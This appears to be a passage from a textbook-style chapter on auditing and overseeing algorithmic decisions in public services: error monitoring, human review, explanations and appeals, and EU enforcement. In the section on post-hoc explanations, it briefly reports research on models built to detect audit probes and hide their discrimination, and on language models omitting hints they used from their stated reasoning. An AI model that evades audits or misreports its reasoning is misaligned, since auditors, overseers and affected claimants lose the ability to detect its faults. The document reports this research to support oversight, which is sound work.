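Audits of deployed systems can examine outcomes for real people, but the records are often incomplete. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. Staff turn an employer's requirements into search terms, use them to search TalentClue, a commercial platform, and choose a shortlist. The audit covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022.

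Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting rates for different kinds of job were less even.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
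| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

An auditor who checked only the totals would have missed the gaps in full-time and better-paid work. But the audit can't show whether those gaps came from the platform, the staff or differences between the candidates. It had no data on qualifications or experience, gender was missing from 24% of records, and the vendor didn't disclose how its platform matched candidates to jobs.

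Some of the figures for small groups are doubtful. The paper reports that 0.077% of the 242 people from outside the EU were put forward to employers, which would be about a fifth of one person. People over 55 make up 15.6% of the local workforce but don't appear in the data. The agency may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

### The Dutch student-grant audit

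DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, paid a grant to students who lived away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a scoring table to help decide which students to check for claiming the grant while living at home. Students got points for their age and their distance from their parents' address, and DUO multiplied the points by a factor for their type of education. Ignoring an adjustment that applied to some students, a 21-year-old living three kilometres from her parents got 65 points. If she was on one of the lowest vocational courses, a factor of 1.2 raised her score to 78, which counted as high risk. If she was at university, a factor of 0.8 lowered it to 52, which counted as average.

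The table didn't mention migration background. But according to Algorithm Audit, which DUO commissioned to investigate, lawyers told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had helped in disputes with DUO (98%) had a migration background. Although students who hire lawyers aren't a random sample, the share was high enough to justify looking further.

In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the scores without access to any individual's migration background. They used software to sort 214,599 students from 2014 into clusters and national statistics to estimate each cluster's make-up.

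| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, typically living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The differences in risk ratings are unsurprising, since the software formed the clusters from the same three characteristics that DUO used for the scores. More importantly, the cluster with the most high-risk ratings also had the highest estimated share of students with a non-European background. To avoid mistaking chance patterns for bias, Holstege and colleagues set aside a fifth of the data for testing the clusters, and required stronger evidence because they were making several comparisons.

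They couldn't calculate how often the ratings were wrong for each group. DUO had established the right answer only for the 3,179 students its staff had reviewed, so the selective labels problem applies here too. In 2024 the government told the lower house of parliament that type of education had not been a justified criterion (Tweede Kamer, 2024). The education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

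Someone who tested only the scoring table would have underestimated the unequal treatment. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often even when their risk scores were low. In another answer to the Tweede Kamer, the minister accepted a finding that manual selection by staff had made the bias worse.

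### Why results expire

At Barcelona Activa, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although Galdón-Clavell found no record of anyone retraining the system or trying to close the gap. The overall shortlisting rate also halved, from about 18% to 9%, which alone would have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points. Women's relative position therefore seems to have improved as well, but the data don't show why. An audit in either year would have been a poor guide to the system's results in the other. Galdón-Clavell concludes that operators should monitor systems continuously, with support from outside firms. She works for such a firm, but her figures support the conclusion.

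Rule changes can have the same effect. After 2015, new students in higher professional education and at university no longer qualified for the Dutch grant. The number of students in the data fell from 248,649 in 2014 to 50,233 in 2019, and Holstege and colleagues had to analyse the two years separately.

People also adapt. Caseworkers who find that most flags are wrong may begin to skim the files, and those who come to trust the tool may stop questioning it. Claimants and their advisers may learn which answers lead to an investigation.

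Levy and Perl would require a new certificate whenever the developer makes a material update or the system's working conditions change. This requirement covers a new model or a new benefit rule, because someone knows when it takes effect. It is less useful when the applicant mix or staff habits shift gradually.

### Language models and wording

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that safety benchmarks can't do for AI what crash tests do for cars, because language models are sensitive to wording. An office can still test a model on a random sample of the files it actually receives.

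The small model in the 2025 study kept the correct label for about 97% of the versions with substituted words and about 94% of those with one wrong letter. Current chatbots are far larger, so these rates may not apply to them. The office could still run a similar test by giving the model two versions of each file, with the same facts in different words or a different order, and counting how often the recommendation changes.

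Such a test can reveal mistakes even when nobody knows the right answers. If the model recommends refusal for one version of a file and approval for the other, at least one recommendation must be wrong, provided the facts allow only one answer. If the recommendation changes for 8% of files, the average error rate across the two versions is at least 4%. A low rate of changes doesn't show that the error rate is low, because a model can be wrong about both versions in the same way.

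The 299-case test requires 299 different files, even if the office tests several versions of each. Ten versions of 30 files give 300 results, but they all depend on the same 30 people's circumstances. The office should count a file as a failure if any version gets the wrong result.

### A monitoring routine

To track the tool's error rate, the benefits office could draw a random sample from all applications. Investigators would check each one without knowing whether the tool had flagged it, and the office would then compare their findings with the tool's flags.

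Suppose a stricter limit now allows the office to wrongly flag no more than 5% of sound applications. Every six months it checks enough applications to find 400 sound ones, which takes about 444 if one in ten needs investigation. The tool would have flagged about 71 of the 444 anyway, so the sample adds about 373 investigations. Most of the people in the sample have done nothing wrong, so the office should check their documents without stopping their payments.

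At an error rate of exactly 5%, the tool would wrongly flag 20 of the 400 on average. It would wrongly flag 28 or more about 4.8% of the time, and 12 or fewer about 3.6% of the time. The office therefore uses 28 and 12 as its thresholds.

| Wrong flags in 400 | What the office can conclude | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | The rate is below 5%, with 95% confidence | Keeps using the tool |
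| 13 to 27 | The rate could be on either side of 5% | Has a caseworker read every flagged file, and doubles the next sample |
| 28 or more | The rate is above 5%, with 95% confidence | Stops using the tool |

The invented tool, with a 10% rate, would produce about 40 wrong flags, and the rule would stop it more than 98% of the time. A tool with a 6% rate is harder to catch, because it would reach 28 only about 23% of the time. In the middle range, the office doesn't know whether the tool meets the limit, so keeping it in use gives it the benefit of the doubt. That is reasonable if a flag leads to a letter. If a flag stops someone's payments, the office should require 12 or fewer wrong flags. It should also require this before launch and before bringing back a tool it has stopped.

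Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. A tool with a rate of exactly 5% has a 39% chance of reaching the threshold of 28 at least once in ten checks. The office can accept that risk or choose a higher threshold, but it shouldn't keep looking at partial results and stop as soon as it gets the result it wants.

A sample of 400 is also too small to support separate conclusions about every group. Only about 133 applicants would be under 30, so testing a limit for younger applicants requires a separate sample. The sample also gives only a rough estimate of how often the tool misses applications that need investigation. It would include about 44 such applications, and the tool would miss about 13 of them, so the true rate of missed cases could be anywhere from about 18% to 44%.

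Between samples, the office can track appeals. Suppose 60 of the 900 wrongly flagged people appeal and 45 win. The success rate is 75%, but the appeals have uncovered only 5% of the wrong flags, so neither figure is the tool's error rate. A sudden change is still a useful warning. If successful appeals double, the tool may have a new fault, or a charity may have started helping people to appeal. Recording why each appeal succeeded would help the office tell these apart. For example, if many of the people who won had two part-time jobs, that would suggest a fault in how the tool handles such cases.

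Before it sees any results, the office should write down the definition of a wrong flag, the sample size, the thresholds and the name of the person who must act on the results. Otherwise, an official with 29 wrong flags could keep the tool running by reclassifying only two of them.

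## Human review, explanation and appeal

Sampling can show that the tool wrongly flags 10% of honest applicants, but it doesn't help the applicants already flagged. To help them, the office needs a way to notice and correct mistakes in individual cases. It can have a person review the decision, and it can explain the decision to the applicant and let her appeal.

Governments often rely on human review, explanation and appeal when they can't agree on an error limit, although each procedure catches only some mistakes. A minister and a claimants' charity may never agree on whether to allow 5% or 10% wrong flags, but both can accept that somebody should read the file before the office acts on a flag. Compliance is also easier to check, because an inspector can see whether the office sent out reasons without knowing who was entitled to what.

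| Safeguard | Mistakes it can catch | Mistakes it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Review of flagged files | Misread documents, unusual circumstances recorded in the file | The 300 cases the tool didn't flag, facts missing from the file |
| Explanation | Wrong facts, irrelevant or unlawful grounds | Patterns that only appear across many cases |
| Appeal | Mistakes that someone notices, can prove and contests in time | Mistakes in the claimant's favour, mistakes against people who don't appeal |

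### What makes a review real

A caseworker who sees only a score of 83 and the word "high" cannot check whether the score is right. To do that, he needs the claimant's documents, the reasons for the score and a way to ask her about anything unclear.

The reviewer also needs enough time for each file. An office that allows five minutes can't expect him to compare a lease with three months of bank statements. Reviewing the 1,600 flagged files takes about 133 hours at five minutes each and 533 hours at 20 minutes.

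A competent caseworker knows both the benefit rules and the tool's weak points, such as a tendency to flag people with two part-time jobs. The caseworker must also have the authority to change the result, not just comment on it.

Finally, disagreeing with the tool must not damage the reviewer's career. If he clears a file that turns out to be fraudulent, his manager may ask why he ignored the flag, but he is unlikely to be questioned for following a wrong one. Albright saw a similar motive in bail judges, who risked less blame when they followed a lenient recommendation.

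A low override rate can be a sign that human review isn't working. If 900 of the 1,600 flags are wrong and caseworkers overturn only 2% of all flags, they catch at most 32 of the 900 errors. With a much more accurate tool, the same 2% could reflect careful work. The office can test the review better by mixing in files whose right answer it already knows and counting how many of the errors reviewers find.

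### Definitions in Europe, Britain and California

European regulators' 2018 guidance on the GDPR requires human oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

Britain wrote "meaningful human involvement" into its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and a minister can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. Most of the detail is in the Information Commissioner's draft guidance, which says human review should happen before the decision takes effect.

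California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decisions in 2025. Companies already using automated tools for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans, have until January 2027 to comply. Under the rules, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the tool's output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. The rules apply to businesses, so they wouldn't cover a public benefits office.

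The three definitions agree on information, competence and authority. None sets a minimum time for a review, and the binding texts don't mention penalties for reviewers who disagree with a system.

In all three places, the special rules for automated decisions do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved, which gives organisations a reason to exaggerate how much reviewing they do. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard its output.

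### How often people catch a system's mistakes

Knowing about over-reliance may not be enough to prevent it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions incorrect. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right grade.

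| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but a wrong suggestion still left the best group wrong more often than right.

People may rely on human advice as heavily as on algorithmic advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 people, the last group all civil servants. Participants received the same prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they were no more likely to follow the algorithm. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, perhaps because the recent childcare benefits scandal had made them alert to discrimination.

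For the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination.

A broader review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding a person tended to help where people were stronger than the AI and to hurt where the AI was stronger. The benefits tool is slightly better than the caseworkers at choosing cases, so a caseworker who second-guesses it from the same data could make the results worse. A caseworker who can ask for a missing payslip has a better chance of improving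 the results, because the payslip gives him information the tool lacks.

The way a system presents its advice also matters. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that systems giving direct answers were associated with growing reliance. When the advice later became wrong, people who had come to rely on it were less able to notice even obvious errors. He gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. He also cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking them was easier than doing the task unaided and people had a good reason to check. The benefits office could ask caseworkers to record their own view before they see the score, but this takes longer, and the office may have bought the tool to save time.

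### Ben Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. His argument has three steps:

1. Evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them.
2. Agencies can still point to the human overseer when someone objects that a system is inaccurate or unfair.
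3. Oversight policies therefore make flawed systems easier to adopt, and shift responsibility from the agencies and vendors that chose them to frontline staff.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review these justifications, and an agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval.

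Imperfect review can still do a lot of good. If caseworkers catch a third of the wrong flags, they spare 300 people an investigation. Green's argument is compatible with this, since it applies when an office uses the review to justify a tool that would be unacceptable without it. The office then needs evidence that reviewers catch a third of the wrong flags, not just an assurance that they read every file. Public approval also has a weakness, because most voters will never claim the benefit.

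### Australia's aged care tool

Australia's aged care assessors meet the people they assess but can't override the Integrated Assessment Tool, which became mandatory in November 2025. One of its algorithms sets the level of home care funding, and another sets the person's priority. According to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, the health department describes the classification algorithm as rules-based, not machine learning.

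Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* reports that a result one level too low can deprive someone of between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year in support. Support ranges from about A$10,700 a year at level 1 to A$78,100 at level 8. The scoring relied on experts' estimates of how much help people would need. There is no public evidence that anyone tested these estimates against the care people actually needed.

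The government removed assessors' discretion because it wanted more consistent results. In the Senate debate recorded in OpenAustralia's *Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill* (2026), it argued that assessors under the previous programme approved 20% to 25% of packages at level 4, the highest, but that the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions. Senator Penny Allman-Payne replied that people in those places might have had greater needs. The percentages don't show whether the needs or the assessors differed, but the department could have tested this by asking assessors from different regions to judge the same files.

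Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports that early guidance promised an override, which the department removed before launch. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, says he found the ban on overrides in a user guide for assessors, but the rule it cited didn't mention them. Assessors can still change what they enter, so one who is convinced that a result is wrong might be tempted to exaggerate the person's needs, which would corrupt the records needed to improve the tool. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the MP Monique Ryan complained that the department blames assessors for inappropriate results. If she is right, the department is holding assessors responsible for results they can't change, much as Green feared.

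A Senate inquiry heard of 834 requests for internal review. Liao gives a total of 989, presumably from a later count. Those requests came in about seven months, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25, so the monthly rate had risen about tenfold. More mistakes could explain the rise, but so could the publicity.

On 2 July 2026, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill would also make decision notices explain how the algorithm was used, and let people assessed since November 2025 ask for a new assessment. The government opposed the bill, citing high costs and a departmental estimate that waits would grow by five months, and instead proposed an escalation route for exceptional cases. In Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care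 assessment tool*, sector leaders argue that professional judgement should be available in every assessment.

In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he said the tool was a "technological black box" without more transparency. It also reports that he recommended a law allowing officials to replace clinically inappropriate results. The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, but the Ombudsman said these involved earlier versions. His investigation didn't establish how often the results were wrong. In Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he says a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system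 is fair and consistent.

A Senate committee has since also called for an override, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The bill had not passed the lower house when iTnews reported on it, and no record of a later vote was found. The government expects its narrower route to open in January 2027 and an independent review to report in the first half of that year.

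Consistency is a legitimate aim, and assessors under pressure from families might raise people's funding too readily. But the department could allow overrides, require written reasons, and examine the files of assessors who override the algorithm far more often than their colleagues. It would also learn where the algorithm goes wrong.

### How a form can narrow an official's reasoning

Officials can also lose discretion when the software they must use doesn't let them enter an answer the rules permit. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) gives the example of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which examiners at the US Social Security Administration must use when they first decide whether someone qualifies for disability benefits.

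The regulations set out five questions: whether the person is working, whether the impairment is severe, whether it is on an official list of disabling conditions, whether the person could do their previous job, and whether they could do any other. eCAT presents these to the examiner on a series of screens with required fields, then produces a standard document that becomes the agency's official explanation. Judges who later review the case rely heavily on that document. If an argument fits none of the fields, the examiner may leave it out, and a judge could not tell that the form was the reason.

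In version 9.0 of eCAT, the agency used the software's settings to stop examiners from deciding claims under one rule about people who can still do heavy work. It did not amend the regulation. The stated purpose was to prevent inadvertent use of the rule, so the change may have prevented mistakes. Required fields can also make examiners consider evidence they would otherwise have skipped. Talbert gives no figures on whether eCAT has changed how many claims succeed.

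His other example is stronger. When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment tool could make, releases fell by half, by one study's estimate.

Software can also block discretion that the legislature has just created. In Australia, a 2022 law gave officials more discretion over whether to cancel a job seeker's payments, but nobody updated the largely automated system to reflect it. The unlawful cancellations continued for more than two years, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) records that the agencies accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations.

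Talbert thinks American agencies should disclose how such software structures decisions. When a change substantially affects the available reasoning or the results, he wants agencies to consider whether the law requires public consultation. If the benefits office's form recorded only whether an application was late, adding a box for "good reason" would restore the caseworker's discretion, provided ticking it could change the result.

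### An account of the system and reasons for a decision

A claimant who asks for an explanation could receive a description of the system, covering what data it uses, how it combines them and how often it is wrong. Or she could receive the reasons for the decision in her case, for example that she gave her rent as £650 but her lease shows £600. The description is more useful to an auditor, but the claimant needs the reasons because she can then reply that the lease is out of date.

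American credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing someone a loan, and "failed to reach a qualifying score" isn't specific enough. Since 2016, French law has let people ask how an algorithm contributed to an official decision about them, including, where appropriate, how it weighted the factors in their case. The law also covers decisions that an algorithm only assisted.

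Another way to explain a refusal is to identify a change that would have reversed it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these "counterfactual explanations" in 2017, partly because they don't require a company to reveal its whole model. Suppose the benefits office also offers hardship loans, and a program gives each applicant 50 points, then:

- adds 1 point for each month in the current job
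- subtracts 2 points for each £100 of debt
- subtracts 10 points if the person moved house in the past year.

The program approves anyone with at least 60 points. An applicant has been in her job for 24 months, owes £600 and moved house in the spring. Her score is 50 + 24 − 12 − 10 = 52, so the program refuses her.

She is 8 points short. She would have been approved if she had £400 less debt, had been in her job eight months longer, or hadn't moved. These explanations are useful in different ways. She could try to pay off some of the debt, and if the record of her move is wrong, she could dispute it.

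The office could mention only the debt and never reveal that it penalises people for moving, a rule that renters might well challenge. A counterfactual also doesn't show that a rule is fair, and it may not remain true. If the office raises the pass mark to 65 while she is paying off the £400, her next application will fail.

### Rights to an explanation in EU law

The EU's Court of Justice considered what explanation a person can demand for an automated decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that the customer couldn't afford it. Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the check, didn't want to reveal how it worked.

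The Court held that the GDPR entitles people in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach their result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell them how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

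If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a blanket exclusion of trade secrets from the right of access. Under the ruling, a company therefore can't refuse a request just by calling its method confidential, but the customer may still not get to see the formula.

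That case concerned automated decisions, but Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions people make with a system's help. It gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must rely on the output of a high-risk system, have a legal or similarly significant effect, and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system, not its developer, must provide the explanation, and the right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one. Since the duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 for most of these uses, Article 86 may have little effect before then.

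Neither right requires the decision to be correct. The phone company could give a perfectly clear account of a bad rule.

### Explanations produced after the fact

Many machine learning models are too complicated for anyone to read, so developers use a second program to explain them. A common method slightly changes the details of one case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The developer then presents the formula's largest terms as the reasons for the decision.

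The simple formula is a different model from the tool, so it can produce the same output for a different reason. Suppose the benefits tool flags people who have moved house often, and most of them pay low rents. A formula based on rent would match many of the tool's flags. A claimant who was told that she was flagged for her low rent would gather evidence about her rent instead of her moves.

A high rate of agreement can be misleading too. The tool leaves 84% of applications unflagged, so a stand-in that never flagged anyone would agree with it 84% of the time. A stand-in that agreed 90% of the time would still disagree on 1,000 of the 10,000 applications, and all 1,000 could be among the 1,600 the tool flagged, which are the ones that need explaining.

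Developers can also hide discrimination deliberately. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built discriminatory models that appeared unbiased when tested with two popular explanation methods. These methods run a model on artificial variations of a case, and the models were built to detect such variations and discriminate only on real data.

Language models can describe their own reasoning, but the description may leave out what influenced the answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates may be out of date. An office would still have to test its own chatbot before giving claimants the chatbot's explanations.

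### Cynthia Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read from the start, rather than black-box models that need a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that an explanation can't be completely faithful to a model unless it is equivalent to the model, which would make the original unnecessary.

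The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin thinks this is often a myth for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of previous convictions. Her example is a short list of rules for predicting whether someone in Broward County, Florida, would be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
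- anyone with more than three previous offences.

The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that they are about as accurate as COMPAS, the score in the ProPublica dispute. They aren't necessarily fair, since one of them treats young men differently from young women, but a defendant can see that rule and challenge it. He can also check whether the court has counted his offences correctly.

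One reply is that the advantage of readable models depends on the data. They have been much less successful with raw images, sound and long documents, where individual inputs mean little alone. Rudin has developed readable models that compare parts of an image with examples, but an office may still find that none handles its scanned letters as well as an opaque model. The office could then use the opaque model to read the letters and a short list of rules to make the decision.

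A system with no published error rates lacks the tested record that defenders of opaque models also appeal to. They argue that such a record matters more than reasons, as it does with aspirin.

Readable models may also help people less than expected. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) studied 3,800 people who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its outputs but no better at deciding when to follow it. They were also worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A caseworker might therefore do no better with a readable tool, although this may not hold for a claimant who has weeks to check a single record.

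Rudin's argument is strong for the benefits office. The office's data are mostly figures and dates, its decisions need reasons, and its simple rule about high rents already finds 600 cases, compared with the tool's 700.

### What an appeal's rules change

An explanation is much more useful if the claimant can act on it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), which grew out of one man's complaint, argues that agencies must be willing to check automated decisions. Rerunning the tool on the same data isn't a check, because a rule-based program will usually return the same result.

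Deadlines determine who can appeal. If the claimant's former employer takes three weeks to send old payslips, she will miss a 14-day appeal deadline, however strong her case is, unless she can appeal first and send them later. There may be more than one deadline. When the US Social Security Administration decides that someone has recovered and is no longer disabled, that person generally has 60 days to appeal but only ten days to ask for payments to continue during the appeal.

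The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is missing. Suppose 200 of the 900 people the tool wrongly flagged and 100 of the 700 it correctly flagged have lost the documents that would settle their cases. If claimants have to prove they are entitled to the money, 200 honest people lose some of it, whereas the office overpays 100 people if it has to prove the claims are wrong. Robodebt in effect put the burden on welfare recipients, many of whom had to find payslips from years earlier to disprove a debt based on averaged income.

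Whether the office suspends its decision during an appeal can matter more than who wins. Suppose claimants receive £150 a week, genuine overpayments average £20 a week, and appeals take ten weeks. If everyone flagged appeals and the office keeps paying, it risks £140,000 in further overpayments, some of which it can recover. If it stops payments first, it withholds £1.35 million from the 900 people who did nothing wrong, and some of them may lose their homes before it repays them.

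In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments, because they may have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it held that disability benefits could stop before a hearing, partly because eligibility didn't depend on financial need. The Court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government. A dissenting justice pointed out that after George Eldridge's payments stopped, his family lost their home and furniture and had to sleep in one bed.

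### Why few appeals don't prove few errors

The invented tool wrongly flags 900 people, and only 60 of them appeal. That could happen if half of the 900 understand the letter, two-fifths of those see grounds for a challenge, and a third of those meet the deadline (900 × ½ × ⅖ × ⅓ = 60). If the letter were clear enough for everyone to understand, appeals would double to 120, even though the tool was no worse. The 300 cases the tool missed produce no appeals, because nobody appeals against a mistake in their favour.

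An office's reversal rate depends on which decisions the total includes. In *Mathews*, the two sides calculated rates ranging from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those that people appealed at a later stage.

Australia's aged care figures vary even more, depending on which decisions are counted. Of the 606 requests for review that the department had finalised by early June 2026, it upheld the original decision in 92 and changed or set it aside in 132. Another 215 people withdrew, and 102 requests had no legal standing. These outcomes account for 541 of the 606 requests. The department changed 59% of the decisions it either upheld or changed, but 22% of all the requests it finalised. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 rate of about 200,000 a year, the department had changed about one in 900 decisions made since November.

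None of these figures is the tool's error rate. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result, so 59% is probably too high. One in 900 is probably too low, because it counts every unchallenged decision as correct. Some people who withdrew may have had a good case but been too ill to continue.

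## Who sets the limits and who enforces them

Someone has to decide how many honest claimants the office may flag, and someone has to be able to stop the office if it exceeds that limit. An appeal can correct one claimant's case, but it doesn't set the limit.

### Four separate jobs

Setting and enforcing a limit for the benefits office involves four jobs:

- making the value judgement, which is how many honest people the office may investigate to find one more case
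- turning that judgement into a standard that two inspectors would apply in the same way, with a definition of a sound application, a ceiling such as 10% and a sample size
- checking compliance, by drawing the sample, counting the wrong flags and publishing the result
- giving redress, by repaying claimants and making the office change or stop the tool.

An organisation that does all four can easily hide a failure. The poor results of the DWP's housing benefit algorithm, for example, became public only because campaigners asked for them. An office that decides what counts as a wrong flag and also tallies them can make its results look better by changing the definition.

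The table gives a rough comparison of who could do these jobs.

| | Expertise | Independence from the operator | Legitimacy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Little technical knowledge | High, unless the government wants the savings | Highest, because voters choose it | Years |
| Regulator | High if well funded | Fairly high, but can grow close to industry | Indirect, from the law that created it | Months or years |
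| Standards body | High | Mixed, because companies send many of the experts | Low | Years |
| Court | Strong on law, weaker on statistics | High | High on rights, lower on budgets | Years |
| Auditor | High | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Low | Weeks or months |
| Ombudsman | Strong on complaints | High | Indirect | Months |
| Operator | Knows its own system best | None | Indirect for a public office, little for a company | Days |

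A legislature has the best claim to make the value judgement, because it answers to both the taxpayers who pay for missed cases and the claimants who suffer from wrong flags. Its accountability is imperfect, since non-citizens who claim benefits usually can't vote. It could require a minister to set and publish a ceiling and defend it in parliament, and leave the sample size to statisticians.

Courts can order redress and strike down unlawful schemes, but they rarely set an acceptable error rate. The court that stopped SyRI didn't say how many wrong risk reports would have been acceptable. An ombudsman can look for patterns across many complaints but usually can't force an agency to act. Australia's ombudsman could only recommend a law to let officials replace the aged care tool's results.

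Dividing the work also has a drawback, because each body can assume that another has made the difficult decision. This could happen under the EU's arrangement.

### How the EU enforces the AI Act

For a company that sells a tool for scoring benefit claims, the AI Act works as follows.

1. The Act sets general duties. The provider must judge the residual risk acceptable under Article 9(5), and the system must be "appropriately" accurate. The provider has to state its accuracy in the instructions, but the Act sets no minimum.
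2. The European Commission asks two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for these duties. Committees of experts draft them, and national standards bodies vote on the drafts.
3. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a provider following the standard meets the duties it covers. A provider may ignore the standard but has to show in some other way that it complies.
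4. The provider assesses its own system, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including welfare, need no outside assessor. Some biometric systems do, and so do AI components of certain products that already needed one.
5. National market surveillance authorities check systems once they are on the market. They can demand documents, order corrections and have a system withdrawn. A company that breaches the high-risk duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

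If the benefits office builds the tool itself, it becomes the provider and does the fourth step on its own work.

The EU developed this method for products such as toys and lifts, whose users can usually see a failure, such as a toy breaking into small pieces, and report it. But a claimant can't tell from a letter whether her flag is part of a pattern, so an authority that waits for complaints will hear about few of the 900 wrong flags. The authority can, however, act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's fundamental rights. This lets a public body overrule the provider's judgement, although probably only after the tool has harmed someone.

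The standards are late; the Commission first wanted them by April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted faster procedures, aiming to finish the main standards by the end of 2026, and opened the first draft to public comment. That draft covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work, so it wouldn't set a limit on wrong flags.

The delay was one of the main reasons the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare, hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. If the standards aren't ready by then, providers will have to interpret the Act themselves, unless the Commission uses its power to write "common specifications".

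### Whether standards bodies decide questions of rights

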